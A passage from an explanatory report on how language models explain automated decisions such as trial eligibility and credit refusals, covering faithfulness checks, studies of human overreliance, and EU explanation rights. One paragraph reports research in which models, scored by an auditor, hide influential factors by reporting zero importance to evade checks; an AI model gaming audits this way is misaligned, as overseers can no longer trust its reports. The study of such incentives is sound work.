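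Pratama and Tseng are clear that this single case can't show how often such errors happen. The language model was also a weak one from 2023, with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt may have contributed to the error too. Pratama and Tseng describe an instruction to translate the evidence and not to infer, but the template they print has no such instruction and calls for a comparison of the applicant with "typical patterns". The prompt also listed the applicant's full profile, which included age, but age wasn't among the four attributions. In that instance, then, the model made up a direction rather than reversing one it had been given.

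### Stronger models and repeated revision

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) tested five stronger models on a similar task. They used 100 predictions about subjects such as exam results, credit and diabetes, each with a table of SHAP attributions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a set of explanations covering the four most important factors in each case, and the researchers chose the worst of four such sets as their starting point. A language model then extracted the rank, direction and value that each text gave to each factor, and a program compared these with the table.

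About 96% of the directions, 90% of the ranks and 99% of the values were right. But each text covered four factors, so 31 of the 100 texts had at least one error.

Each of the five models then revised the texts twice, with feedback from "critic" programs. The table shows how many of the 100 texts still had a reported error afterwards:

| Model | Told which factor had which kind of error | Also told how to fix it | Also given advice on flow |
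|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

In its best setting, Claude stated every direction correctly, along with 99.0% of the ranks and 99.8% of the values. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so reversals like those in the credit case are probably uncommon with a current model and a round of checking.

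The advice on flow undid most of the gain. A critic that checked only for smooth writing might suggest grouping similar factors, which changed their order, or reversing a factor's direction so that the text made more sense. The original writer had the same tendency. In one student's case, the attributions showed that having no family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the text said it lowered the chance. A language model is most likely to "correct" a reason that is true but surprising. Trial rules contain some reasons of this kind, such as a requirement for more advanced cancer.

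Attributions aren't logical rules, though, so the study's scores don't carry over directly. Attributions are ranked by importance, but the conditions in a rule may not be. If a patient has an eGFR of 38 and takes warfarin, either fact is enough for a refusal, so there is no "second most important reason". And a list of attributions contains no "and", "or" or "unless", so the study couldn't test whether models preserve them. Attributions can also misdescribe the model they are meant to explain, as Hospital B's surrogate rule did.

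### Fixed templates

One way to avoid wording errors is to keep the language model from choosing the words. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *ABDA-NL*, a tool for exploring arguments, and demonstrate it on *Popov v. Hayashi*, a legal dispute over a baseball. A glossary gives every symbol a plain description and, where needed, separate wording for its negation. The program fits these descriptions into fixed sentence patterns, with "necessarily" for rules without exceptions and "normally" for rules with them. One rule comes out as: if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked, then normally he had full control.

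A template for the trial patient might produce:

> Not eligible. Required: eGFR of at least 45. Recorded: 38 (laboratory report, 9 March). Anticoagulant use: unknown. This does not affect the outcome.

It's stiff, but every phrase corresponds to one piece of the derivation, and the same derivation always produces the same text.

ABDA-NL uses a language model only for features that the interface marks as optional. The model can propose a new rule, which takes effect only after the user has seen it in formal notation and approved it. It can also answer questions about the case. Before showing an answer, the server checks that every cited document exists and that every quotation appears in the passages the model received. If a draft fails, the server sends it back to the model once. If the second draft also fails, the user sees a short notice instead.

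Bowers and colleagues describe checks on each answer that cover only its citations and quotations. They instruct the model to repeat the reasoning engine's conclusions, but they test whether it does so only before admitting it to the service. An answer could still quote the court correctly and misstate which conclusion the engine had accepted.

With templates, the risk of misstating the logic lies in the glossary that supplies the wording. If the glossary worded "takes no anticoagulant" as "anticoagulant use not recorded", every summary that used the phrase would repeat the mistake. But a pharmacist could find that error by reading the glossary once, whereas someone has to check every free-text summary.

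Length is harder to deal with. The baseball case involves 77 arguments, and while users can expand the ones they want on a screen, a letter has to leave most of them out. Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, offer a compromise for mathematical proofs, in which a language model puts each step into words separately, then summarises the results by following the structure of the proof. A reviewer can compare each sentence with a single step, although the model could still drop a condition when it summarises.

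### Tracing names, numbers and directions

If a language model does write the text, a program can check it before anyone reads it. Pratama and Tseng propose three tests:

- Every factor in the text was in the evidence that the model received.
- Every direction in the text matches the sign of the attribution.
- The text mentions the most influential factor.

The credit explanation fails all three, and they recommend that a system fall back on a template when that happens.

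He and Martens describe the tests as automatic, with no need for another model. That is true of looking up a factor's name, but something has to recognise that "hurt their chances" is a claim about direction, and they used a language model for that. Given the same 100 texts twice, the model flagged 31 as faulty the first time and 30 the second. Having five models vote on each text made errors rarer but didn't eliminate them. Of 18 misreadings that survived the vote, four were cases where all five models were wrong. He and Martens also didn't look for faulty texts that had passed the check, because an earlier validation had found none.

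Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, use a more thorough audit. Their system estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college, and explains the estimate in words. For one student, the calculation was:

**0.2289 − 0.1028 + 0.0688 + 0.0201 = 0.2150**

The calculation starts with the average effect for all students. It subtracts the total of three contributions that lowered the estimate for this student, adds the total of two that raised it, and ends with a remainder that the named factors don't explain. The audit has four layers:

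1. The figures add up, every factor cited in the calculation appears in the text with its value and contribution, and every number in the text comes from the calculation.
2. The factors named are the ones that influenced the estimate most.
3. The recommended action is the right one, judged against the original estimate or, in a simulation, against the truth.
4. The system doesn't recommend the course to students whom it would harm.

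For 1,834 students, 98.8% of the texts passed the wording checks. The rest had small errors, such as a word giving the wrong direction for a minor contribution. The model that wrote them had about 2 billion active parameters, fewer than phi-2, so size alone probably doesn't explain the credit failure. But it was newer, and Pan and colleagues had trained it on thousands of explanations that had already passed the audit.

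The other layers were less reassuring. The original estimates were against the course for 34 of the 1,834 students, but the trained model recommended it to all of them. In a simulation where 97% of people benefited from a treatment, 99.8% of the texts passed the wording checks even when the estimates behind them were noisy. Yet with those estimates, the system recommended the treatment to every person it would clearly harm. A text can therefore match its calculation even when the calculation is wrong. Outside a simulation, nobody knows for certain whom a treatment would harm, so the fourth layer is the hardest to apply.

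A check that covers only what the text mentions has another weakness, because a text can pass by mentioning less. He and Martens, for instance, counted a value as correct if the text gave a vague word such as "many" and no number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, work out what happens when a model earns a score for reporting how much each factor influenced its answer. Let p be the reported influence, from 0 to 1, and Δ the true influence, meaning the chance that altering the factor changes the answer. If an auditor estimates Δ from n alterations, the expected penalty is:

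**(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) ÷ n**

The second term comes from chance error in the auditor's estimate, so it penalizes even an honest report. With Δ = 0.5 and three alterations, that penalty is about 0.083. If auditors concentrate on the factors reported as important, a model can avoid the penalty by reporting zero importance. When Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models switched almost every time between hiding factors and reporting them honestly, depending on how the auditor chose what to check.

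Their remedy is to reserve some checks for every factor, whatever the report contains. This is easy with a trial rule because a program can require the summary to account for all four conditions. The incentive matters most if developers train the writing model to pass the check.

### Translating the summary back into logic

Tracing names and numbers won't catch the "or" sentence about the trial, since every factor and number in it is correct. To catch it, a hospital could give the sentence to a second language model, have it write the corresponding formula, and use a solver to compare that formula with the original:

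- Protocol: **eGFR(p) ≥ 45 ∧ ¬TakesAnticoagulant(p)**
- Summary: **eGFR(p) ≥ 45 ∨ ¬TakesAnticoagulant(p)**

The solver looks for a patient who meets the criteria in either the summary or the protocol, but not both. It would find, for example, that someone with an eGFR of 38 who takes no anticoagulant meets the summary's criteria but not the protocol's.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a longer version on 227 rules from two Texas codes, one on traffic and one on wildlife. A model turned each rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent, and they were for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the code and the model. When the model diagnosed which step had failed and repaired it, up to three times, the range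 rose to 79% to 86%. The rate reached 95% in one setting where Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the failures and GPT-5.2 did everything else.

The rules that repair did not fix often had the features that make clinical criteria difficult. An exception came back as a positive statement, which reversed its meaning. Nested "and" and "or" conditions came back with a different structure, and a threshold that depended on another quantity came back without that dependency.

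Failing the test didn't usually mean that the first formula was wrong. One of the researchers checked 25 rules without knowing which had passed, and found a minor fault in one of the 14 that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed. In the other eight failures, the meaning must have changed later. Claude attributed more than half of its failures to the last step, which turns English back into logic. A hospital that used back-translation to check summaries would rely on that same step, so many of the alarms would probably be false.

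Passing the check doesn't prove that the first formula is right either. If it omits a condition, the second may omit it too, and the two will agree. With a summary, the checking model could also fill in something the text leaves out. "Your kidney function is too low" contains no threshold, but a model that has been given the protocol might still write eGFR(p) < 45. The checking model shouldn't be given the protocol, because the patient hasn't seen it.

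Some back-translation tests don't use a solver. *VeriTrans* (2026) scores how closely the wording of the back-translated text matches the original, and acknowledges that this doesn't test whether the meaning is the same. Changing "and" to "or" would hardly affect the score. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead compares the two versions clause by clause in both directions. For the trial, every condition in the derivation would need a matching clause in the summary, and vice versa. This check would reveal the missing assumption about anticoagulants and show a reviewer where it belongs.

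Clark and Katz's grammar-based program could replace the second language model, which would remove the risk of two models making the same mistake. However, the program handles only restricted English, and a template could probably produce a summary that simple.

Applied to the five sentences about the trial patient, the checks would do roughly this:

| Error | Tracing names and numbers | Comparing directions | Back-translation with a solver |
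|---|---|---|---|
| Age added as a reason | Caught only if the program compares the text with the minimal reason, not the whole factor table | Caught | Caught |
| Stage IV counted against the patient | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Anticoagulant assumption dropped | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "And" turned into "or" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Kidney function "one of several considerations" | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |

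The checks fail in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a formal language, has one model compare the original with the translation directly and also runs a back-translation. Any substantive mismatch blocks automatic acceptance.

### Emphasis and tone

Logic has no symbol for emphasis. These two sentences translate into the same formula:

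- "The patient meets the age and cancer-stage requirements, but their eGFR is 38."
- "The patient's eGFR is 38, but they meet the age and cancer-stage requirements."

In logic, "but" means the same as "and" (∧), and the order of the conditions makes no difference. To a reader, though, "the case meets the first condition but not the second" sounds like a refusal, while "the case does not meet the second condition but does meet the first" sounds like a case that might still succeed.

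He and Martens came closest to measuring emphasis, because attributions at least supply a ranking to compare with the text. But their check worked least well on emphasis. Words such as "slightly", "minor" and "marginally" don't have a clear order, so models disagreed about which factor a text presented as more important.

In one student's explanation, the four factors were in the right order, but the sentence about the least important one began with "most critically". The checking model detected the problem, but the critic's instructions to the writer were to move the sentence, which was already in the right place, and to change nothing else, so the phrase stayed in.

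A rule can partly replace a ranking. A program could require the summary to open with the minimal sufficient reason and present it as decisive, which would rule out calling it "one of several considerations". A test to distinguish "just short of the limit" from "well below the limit" would be much harder to write. Both could describe an eGFR of 38 when the trial requires 45, but they might lead a patient to different decisions about asking for another blood test. Choosing between them takes a clinical judgement about whether the result is likely to improve, which the trial's rule does not cover.

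## How explanations affect the people who decide

A doctor who reads the summary for the 61-year-old patient can accept or reject the recommendation. *Appropriate reliance* usually means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*.

An explanation can make people agree with a system more often without improving their decisions. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 recommendations about trial eligibility, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

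| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 72 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

In this invented case, the doctor accepts 88 of the 100 recommendations, up from 72, and would probably report more trust in the system if surveyed. But the doctor accepts eight more wrong recommendations as well as eight more right ones, so the number of correct decisions stays at 76. Accepting all 100 recommendations without reading them would have produced 80 correct decisions.

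*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging people's reliance on AI advice by how the decision turns out. Two borrowers might submit identical applications and get the same prediction, but only one of them defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and ignored it in the other, though nothing distinguished them at the time. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people defer to the system when it is more likely than they are to be right. The choice of definition matters less for trial eligibility, where the protocol and the patient's condition already determine the right answer.

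### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. For example, if a program reports that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, unless the program also draws the path, in which case the person only has to check that the line doesn't cross a wall.

When checking is easy, even a poor system can help. Suppose a system is right 10% of the time and its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who gets 80% of cases right alone could accept the answers that pass the check and work out the rest:

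**0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82**

Together they get 82% right, which is better than either could do alone. Fok and Weld looked for this kind of joint improvement in 29 experimental comparisons. They found it in all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the system's answer. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people did as well when they saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known.

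Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea directly in five studies with 731 participants. People chose the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which sometimes suggested the wrong one. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

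On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following a line was much easier than searching the maze. Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" contained the same information but worked less well than highlighting and no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

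Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simple version, where a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile if:

**cost of checking < chance of an error × cost of an error**

Checking must also take less effort than doing the task from scratch. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is wrong, and each mistake creates two hours of extra work for a doctor. The doctor can then justify spending up to 2.4 minutes checking each recommendation, which is enough to open a laboratory report but not to reread a long file. If the system improves to one wrong recommendation in 500, the limit falls to about 14 seconds. A wrong refusal could harm the patient far more than the doctor, so a doctor who considers only their own time will check too little.

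### Which parts of the summary are cheap to check

Fok and Weld's test gives different answers for different parts of the trial summary:

| What the doctor wants to confirm | What it takes |
|---|---|
| The eGFR was 38 | Opening the cited laboratory report |
| 38 is below the limit of 45 | Comparing two numbers |
| The protocol sets the limit at 45 | Opening the cited section |
| The file has no medication list | Searching the whole file |
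| No later blood test contradicts the 38 | Searching the file for other results |
| The formal rule includes every condition in the protocol | Comparing the rule with the whole protocol |

The cited numbers are quick to check, like the highlighted path in the maze. A claim that a record is missing is harder to check, like a claim that the maze has no exit, because no single passage can confirm it.

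An error in the rule is the hardest kind to catch from the summary. If someone left out the requirement for a blood test within 28 days, every number and citation could still be correct. To find the omission, the doctor would have to read the protocol closely, and could then decide the case without the system. Since the same rule applies to every patient, it makes more sense for the hospital to have specialists check it once, before anyone uses it.

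The outcome also affects how much work checking takes, because one failed condition is enough for a refusal but eligibility requires all four to be met. Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in the maze, where a valid path proves that there is a way out but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on Raven matrices and on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A Raven matrix is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the participant chooses the panel that completes the pattern.

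In the first study, 27 students answered each Raven puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, which hardly changed their confidence. The explanation did not raise accuracy further (it was 48.8%), but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

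The second study divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer by itself or with a language-model explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Every group with AI help received six right answers and four wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues measured *error recovery*, the share of wrong AI answers that participants replaced with the right one:

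| Raven puzzles | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |

For six right answers and four wrong ones, these figures give an overall accuracy of 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities. The pattern is much the same as in the invented table, with more agreement, less resistance to errors and little change in overall accuracy.

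The difference in recovery is large but uncertain. The test across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold. The two groups also received answers from different AI models, so wrong answers may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other. To recover, participants had to solve the puzzle as well as reject the AI's answer, and people working alone solved only 24.6% of puzzles. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was first titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and made a much stronger claim about fluent explanations. The revised version makes no general claim that such explanations mislead people.

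The LSAT results went the other way. Each of four groups of 20 students again received six right answers and four wrong ones:

| LSAT questions | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

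People who saw language-model explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Participants could compare an explanation of a verbal argument directly with the argument, but they had to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. That fits the theory about checking, though the two studies also used different models. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

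A summary of a trial decision is closer to the LSAT case, since the rule, the records and the explanation are all in words and numbers. But unlike a doctor with a long file, the students had the whole problem on one screen.

### Doctors reading cited answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

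Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The effect of the citations depended on whether the model was right:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

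When the model was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can look convincing because it is about the right disease or drug, even if it doesn't establish the answer.

The study doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have rated its citations more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. And without a group that saw answers but no citations, nobody can tell how much of the overall improvement came from the citations and how much came from thinking about the question twice.

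The doctors also had to rate every passage before they could continue, a step many would probably skip in ordinary use. Sun cites research on information searches in which links to evidence reduced overreliance, although few people opened the sources.

Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions found better diagnostic performance, and four found no significant change. However, many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations.

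### Caseworkers, social workers and judges

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food assistance, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked without help, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose which suggestions were wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

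The control group answered 49% correctly, compared with 70.4% for those with suggestions. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, the effect depended on what the chatbot suggested:

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

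Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. The caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. Those whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate answered only 76.3% of the questions correctly.

The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Gosciak and colleagues think exact quotations from the policy might help, and are studying whether citations improve accuracy. But they warn that caseworkers need the time and motivation to read them, and nearly 37% of participants failed an attention check.

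People can use a system's advice selectively. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection social workers saw a risk score and decided for themselves how to use it. They investigated no more of the children with the highest scores than before, but the children they chose turned out to be more vulnerable. Relying slightly more on the score would have brought no significant further benefit. The social workers may have known things that the score left out, so disagreeing with a system isn't necessarily underreliance.

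There is less evidence about judges. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in the courts and finds that AI advice has so far had little or no effect on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. He also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to the advice.

### Explanations in the form of rules

Few experiments test the kind of explanation that a solver's derivation provides. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) comes fairly close. In this study, 288 people, few of whom had experience with loans, decided whether to accept or reject eight loan applications. Participants worked alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. The explanations used similar past cases, the weight of each factor, rules, or *counterfactuals*, which describe changes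 that would reverse the prediction.

The main test found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, but another 12 complained that the rules lacked reasoning or were hard to follow. Medical students had similar trouble with MYCIN, whose rules included conditions but not the reasons they mattered.

Counterfactuals were harder to understand but showed signs of improving accuracy, though the result (p = .0149) didn't meet the study's stricter threshold of .01. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a study of business processes. Participants found rules the most satisfying and easiest to understand, but counterfactuals improved their performance more. These results are mildly encouraging for summaries that include pivotal conditions,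 and they are a reason not to choose a format by asking readers which they like best.

### Why trust is a different outcome from accuracy

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave others no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

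The press release attributes much of the effect to people feeling that they were treated with respect, which is a good reason for courts to explain their rulings. But it gives no measure of whether the rulings were right, and the trust score would rise even if they were wrong. An explanation that discourages an appeal avoids a pointless case if the ruling is correct, but leaves the mistake in place if it is wrong.

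Trust affects decisions in a similar way. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in a chatbot answered more accurately when it was right and less accurately when it was wrong. More trust therefore improves average accuracy if the system is usually right, but makes its errors harder to catch.

Clinicians may accept wrong recommendations even when they trust them less than right ones. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study made up mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite trusting them less, and rejected about one in six of the right ones. A hospital that asked its staff only about trust would have missed these errors.

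Making people think before they see the AI's explanation, for example by imposing a delay, can reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures like this did so, and participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers.

### What explanations are good for besides the decision at hand

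Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice. They accept that explanations may be more useful for other purposes, including learning, finding faults and meeting legal requirements.

A new trial coordinator who reads 50 summaries may learn which conditions most often exclude patients and where to find the evidence. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot's plain-language summaries of benefits manuals made the rules easier for caseworkers to learn, though use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. An explanation's format may affect what people remember. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predicted a model's outputs with and without an explanation in view. Those who had learned from rules did significantly better while the rules were visible, which suggests that people find rules easier to follow than to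 recall.

Comparing explanations across cases can also expose faults that no single case would reveal. If 30 refused patients from one clinic all have a recorded eGFR of exactly 30, an auditor might suspect that the language model is copying a number printed on the clinic's form. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, but an auditor looking for faults needs faithful explanations. Hospital B's letters, which cited kidney function when age probably determined the outcome, would lead the auditor to check the wrong part of the system.

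A detailed explanation can also record who was responsible for each judgement. For the trial patient, the record might show that the language model read the eGFR as 38, a nurse compared it with the laboratory report, the trial's investigators set the limit at 45, and the doctor accepted the recommendation. If the 38 turns out to be a misreading, the hospital can see which check failed. A signature alone wouldn't show whether the doctor had checked anything, so the system should also record which documents the doctor opened and why they overrode any recommendation.

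## Whether the explanation lets the affected person contest the decision

The doctor who reads the summary for the 61-year-old patient can open the laboratory report and overrule the system, but the patient usually can't do either. The patient can accept the refusal, try to change whatever led to it, or argue that it is wrong, and has little information besides the explanation.

### What a refused person needs

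The information people need to contest a refusal depends on their grounds for disputing it. A patient has to know that the decision used the blood test of 9 March to argue that the laboratory mixed up two samples, and has to know where the limit comes from to argue that it has an exception. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on this point. She argues that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination needs to see which factors counted.

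The summary from the first hospital gives the patient most of this:

| What the patient needs | What they can do with it | What the summary gives |
|---|---|---|
| The reason that decided the case | Respond to that reason and ignore the rest | An eGFR below 45 |
| The facts used | Correct a wrong one | A result of 38, from the laboratory report of 9 March |
| What the system assumed | Supply the missing evidence | No assumption behind the refusal; anticoagulant use is unknown but irrelevant to it |
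| The authority for the rule | Check the wording and look for exceptions | Section 4.2 of the protocol, with no version or date |
| What would change the outcome | Decide whether to reapply | Nothing directly |

The last gap matters most, but two more sentences would fill it:

> A new eGFR of 45 or more would remove this reason for refusal. You would then qualify only if you take no anticoagulant and still meet the other requirements.

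Telling people what would change the outcome can also be dangerous. If one of the changes is to stop taking warfarin, a patient desperate to join the trial might stop without asking anyone. A letter to that patient should tell them to talk to their doctor before changing any medicine.

The summary also omits whom to contact and by what date, and whether a person reviewed the recommendation. None of this can be derived from the rule, so someone has to add it.

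### The credit score that contradicted the decision

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) arose from a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it sent her a score and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. But the score showed very good credit standing, and the Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

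The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that this requires explaining "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how the actual assessment reached its result and why that result differed from the score sent to CK.

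Hospital B's letter would probably fail this test, because it states a kidney rule that the network never applied. But the Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result, which a company can produce after the decision. Hospital B could rerun its network with an eGFR of 60 and report the result. That report would be true of the network even if the hospital produced it later. The important thing seems to be that the explanation describes the system that made the decision, which a surrogate rule might not do.

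The Austrian court also wanted to know whether people must be able to check that an explanation is accurate. Its expert had proposed that CK should receive:

- the data about her that went into the score;
- the formula;
- the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data would get the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the rest.

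The Court's answer requires a truthful explanation but doesn't expressly entitle CK to this kind of proof. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator might therefore detect a false explanation that the person couldn't check.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which leaves a large gap. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier Court ruling that narrows the gap by treating a credit score as the decision itself when a lender gives it a determining role. By analogy, the right might still apply to a hospital where a doctor approves every recommendation without looking, but it probably wouldn't if the doctor makes up their own mind.

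The law on loans has just become broader. According to SmarterArticles, Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026 and covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also ask for a person to step in, give their own view, and request a review of the decision. A fitted rule that misidentifies the lender's reasons would explain a different assessment from the one the borrower asked about, so it should not be enough here either.

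### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if they aren't fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

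These are the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. A system that screens patients for a clinical trial may well not be on the list.

On paper, this right has been in force since 2 August 2026, though the date is hard to establish. Before lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave that date. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. It did this by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no date of its own, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it.

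People may not be able to use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every Annex III system in use in December 2026, though public authorities' systems lose it on 2 August 2030. Neither provision mentions Article 86, so a court could still read them differently.

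Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme, takes this to mean the article matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. BEUC reads it the same way but stresses that the AI Act and the GDPR complement each other.

Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", so an organisation might argue that a summary fitted after the decision is enough if it gives a reasonable account of the case. That argument seems weak to me when the fitted rule is wrong, because a factor that played no part in the decision can hardly be one of its main elements.

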